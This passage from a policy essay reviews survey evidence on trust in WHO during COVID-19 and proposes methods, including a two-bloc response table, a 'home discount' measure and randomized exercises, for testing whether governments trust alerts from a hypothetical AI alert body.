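Surveys of Americans during the pandemic found that trust in WHO divided strongly by party. By June 2020, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on World Health Organization split along partisan lines* (2020) reported that conservative Republicans were less likely to trust information from WHO. Bayram and Shields surveyed a representative sample of Americans for *Who Trusts the WHO?* (2021). Democrats, liberals and people who favoured international cooperation were more likely to trust WHO's competence and integrity, while Republicans, conservatives and nationalists were less likely to. Trust in WHO's competence was associated with more preventive behaviour, though trust in the American health agency, the CDC, mattered more.

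Bayram and Shields were right to ask about competence and integrity separately. A government that thinks a body is incompetent expects it to miss or misread emergencies, while one that thinks it is dishonest expects false alarms about some countries and silence about others. Better analysts would help only with the first problem.

*Risk communication during COVID-19* found that on average 59.8% of respondents in seven European countries trusted WHO's information on the disease and 15.5% did not. Trust ranged from 49.9% in France to 64.7% in Denmark. *In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust?* reports trust scores from 1 to 10 given by people in eight places. Global health organisations averaged 6.97, below national health organisations at 7.30 and health experts at 7.83. Hong Kong was the only place where people scored global bodies above national ones, by 6.54 to 6.37. The gap is small,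 and opinion in Hong Kong is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing think.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of a particular message. Kobayashi (2023), in *No Entry in a Pandemic*, studied American support for border closures. According to a summary by Grépin and her colleagues, people generally favoured restrictions, but less so once they understood WHO's position. If so, WHO's advice could persuade American voters even when their president was about to withdraw the country from the organisation.

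*In International Organizations We Trust?* (Chang, Oh and Thompson, 2025) describes a planned experiment that compares trust in WHO's recommendations on border restrictions with trust in those of public health experts. Without that comparison, low trust in WHO might only mean that people distrust anyone who tells them to keep the border open.

Ryan Brutger and Richard Clark have used survey experiments to study how Americans' support for international organisations depends on what the United States pays and how much influence it has. Support differs from belief, since a voter who resents the cost of an organisation may still believe its warnings. An AI alert body could adapt the method to test suspicion of Chinese money. It could show all respondents the same alert, tell a random half that China was the body's largest funder, and ask everyone how likely they thought the emergency was. Repeating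 the experiment in other countries, with the United States named instead of China, would show whether the suspicion applied to China in particular or to any large funder.

### Why polls may not show what governments believe

Public opinion polls are weak evidence of whether officials trust an alert. Officials have information about the evidence behind it, see intelligence reports, answer to an employer and must decide what to do, while poll respondents usually have no such information and no decision to make. Polls also tend to ask about an organisation in general, but someone who approves of WHO's vaccination work may doubt its account of a particular outbreak. In countries where criticising official policy is risky, respondents may give the safe answer.

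Public opinion may also follow the government's line. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, which compared 40 countries, found that the pandemic lowered confidence in WHO and suggested that people largely adopt their government's attitude. Polls would then reflect what ministers had already said. They would still be useful to an alert body, because leaders who have taught their voters to distrust the body will find it harder to act on its next warning.

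Published criticism has similar limits. *Why We Need to Talk About the Criticism of the WHO* describes a 2025 review that screened more than 2,000 studies from six databases and kept 11, published between 2021 and 2024. The review found six recurring complaints, about delay, communication, unequal access to vaccines, weak coordination, dependence on donors, and trust. Most concern effectiveness, and a body could fail on all of them while treating every state alike.

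The review included only English-language, peer-reviewed work, so it would miss most of what Chinese or Russian officials said to their own audiences. It also repeats two of the weaker charges against WHO, that it was late to use the word "pandemic" and that it ignored warnings from Taiwan. The review is a good guide to what critics of a new body would say, but a weaker guide to whether they would be right.

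### A test with two blocs

Trust matters most when an alert is unwelcome, so a test has to compare how states respond to alerts about themselves and alerts about their rivals. Suppose the members of an AI alert body fall roughly into bloc A, around the United States, and bloc B, around China. For each alert, an evaluator records which bloc's model it concerned and what share of each bloc's members acted on it. The table gives three invented results.

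| Pattern | A's members, alerts about A | A's members, alerts about B | B's members, alerts about A | B's members, alerts about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bloc discounts bad news about itself | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Bloc A acts less on every alert | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Both blocs act less on alerts about B | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |

The overall response rate is 55% in every row, so a body that published only that figure could not tell these situations apart. A simple calculation picks out the first:

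home discount = average response to alerts about the other bloc − average response to alerts about one's own bloc

It is 50 points in the first row (80 minus 30) and zero in the others. The two blocs' average response rates differ only in the second row, where B responds 50 points more often than A. Average response rates differ by the subject of the alert only in the third row, where alerts about A draw a response 50 points more often than alerts about B. Real results would mix all three patterns.

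The result in the third row could mean that both blocs think the body is too quick to accuse B's companies. That would be a serious finding, because A has no reason to protect them. It could also mean that the alerts about B were less urgent or less well supported. An evaluator could check this by removing the country's name from each alert and having outside experts rate its severity and evidence.

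A large home discount can appear even when every state believes the body equally, because suspending a model hurts its home country far more than blocking some traffic hurts a foreign one. The evaluator should therefore compare responses that burden both sides about equally, such as searching their own networks. If the discount disappears for those responses, the unequal burden probably caused it, rather than distrust.

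### Telling distrust from low exposure

The second pattern has several innocent explanations. Bloc A's members may rarely use the systems that the agents attack. Or they may have acted before the alert because their intelligence services told them first. In 2020, 27 states restricted their borders before WHO's declaration. An evaluator who counted only actions taken after the alert would score the best-informed bloc as the least trusting, so evaluators should put states that had already acted in their own category.

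A state's political position can also affect how it responds to alerts. Ge (2025) argues in *Empowered by Information* that when WHO spreads information about outbreaks, politically isolated states in particular become more cooperative. If that holds for AI, a more isolated bloc might respond more to alerts, whatever it thought of the people who wrote them.

To separate these explanations, the evaluator could look at alerts about dangers that threatened both blocs equally, such as the agents attacking software that both used. If A's members still acted on 30% of these alerts and B's on 80%, exposure would not explain the gap. The evaluator could then check whether A acted when the same warning came from an ally or its own cyber agency. If A acted on those warnings but not on the secretariat's, it probably distrusted the secretariat. If it acted on neither, it probably thought the danger was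 small or the response too expensive.

The most direct method is to ask officials for two numbers, the probability of an emergency before they read the alert and the probability afterwards. Dividing the odds afterwards by the odds before reveals the ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate that they attribute to the body:

strength of alert = [after ÷ (1 − after)] ÷ [before ÷ (1 − before)]

An alert's strength is the factor by which it raises an official's odds. An official who moves from 5% to 49% gives the alert a strength of about 18, and one who moves from 5% to 14% gives it about 3. If the answers from B's officials gave a strength of 18 and those from A's gave 3, A trusted the body less. If both gave 18 and A still did nothing, the reason would be what A stood to lose by acting or how exposed it was. The calculation works whatever the official's threshold or starting belief, but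 officials may not want to give honest numbers to a body they distrust.

### Exercises and real alerts

No two real incidents are the same, which makes responses to their alerts hard to compare. An exercise can avoid this problem. The organisers write a single case file about an escaped model and change only the developer's country. Each official receives one version at random, along with an alert, then chooses a response and gives the two probabilities. Any difference in answers between the groups must come from the country's name or from chance.

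If ten officials from a bloc read each version, three might act on the alert about their own side and eight on the alert about the rival. A gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if the country made no difference. With twenty officials reading each version and the same rates (six against sixteen), it would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. A body could therefore detect a large home discount with 40 officials from each bloc, but would need many more to detect a gap of 10 percentage points.

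Real alerts give less information about trust than the number of member states suggests. If ten allies wait to see what Washington does and then copy it, their ten responses count as only one independent response. Worsnop and her colleagues faced the same problem in 2020 and excluded the Schengen countries, which share an external border, from their count because they had acted together. An alert body might issue only two or three serious alerts in its first few years, so for some time it would have to test trust mainly through exercises.

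Officials in an exercise lose nothing by acting boldly, and the people who attend may resemble Al-Abri more than the ministers who overruled him. The organisers could invite the officials who would make the real decision and simulate its consequences, such as an angry call from the company whose model they have suspended. They could also compare the results with how states respond to routine notices, which would be frequent enough to provide useful data. If a government's officials trusted the body in every exercise but its agencies never searched their networks after a notice, the evaluator should give more weight to what the agencies did.

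The secretariat should not judge whether its own alerts work. An outside group could publish in advance which actions count, how long governments have to take them and how it will sort alerts by bloc, so that nobody can change the definitions later to get a better result. Governments that know they are being scored may take easy, visible steps to look cooperative, and some will refuse to report what they did on secret networks. Their silence should count as missing data, because scoring it as inaction would make the most secretive bloc look like the most distrustful one.
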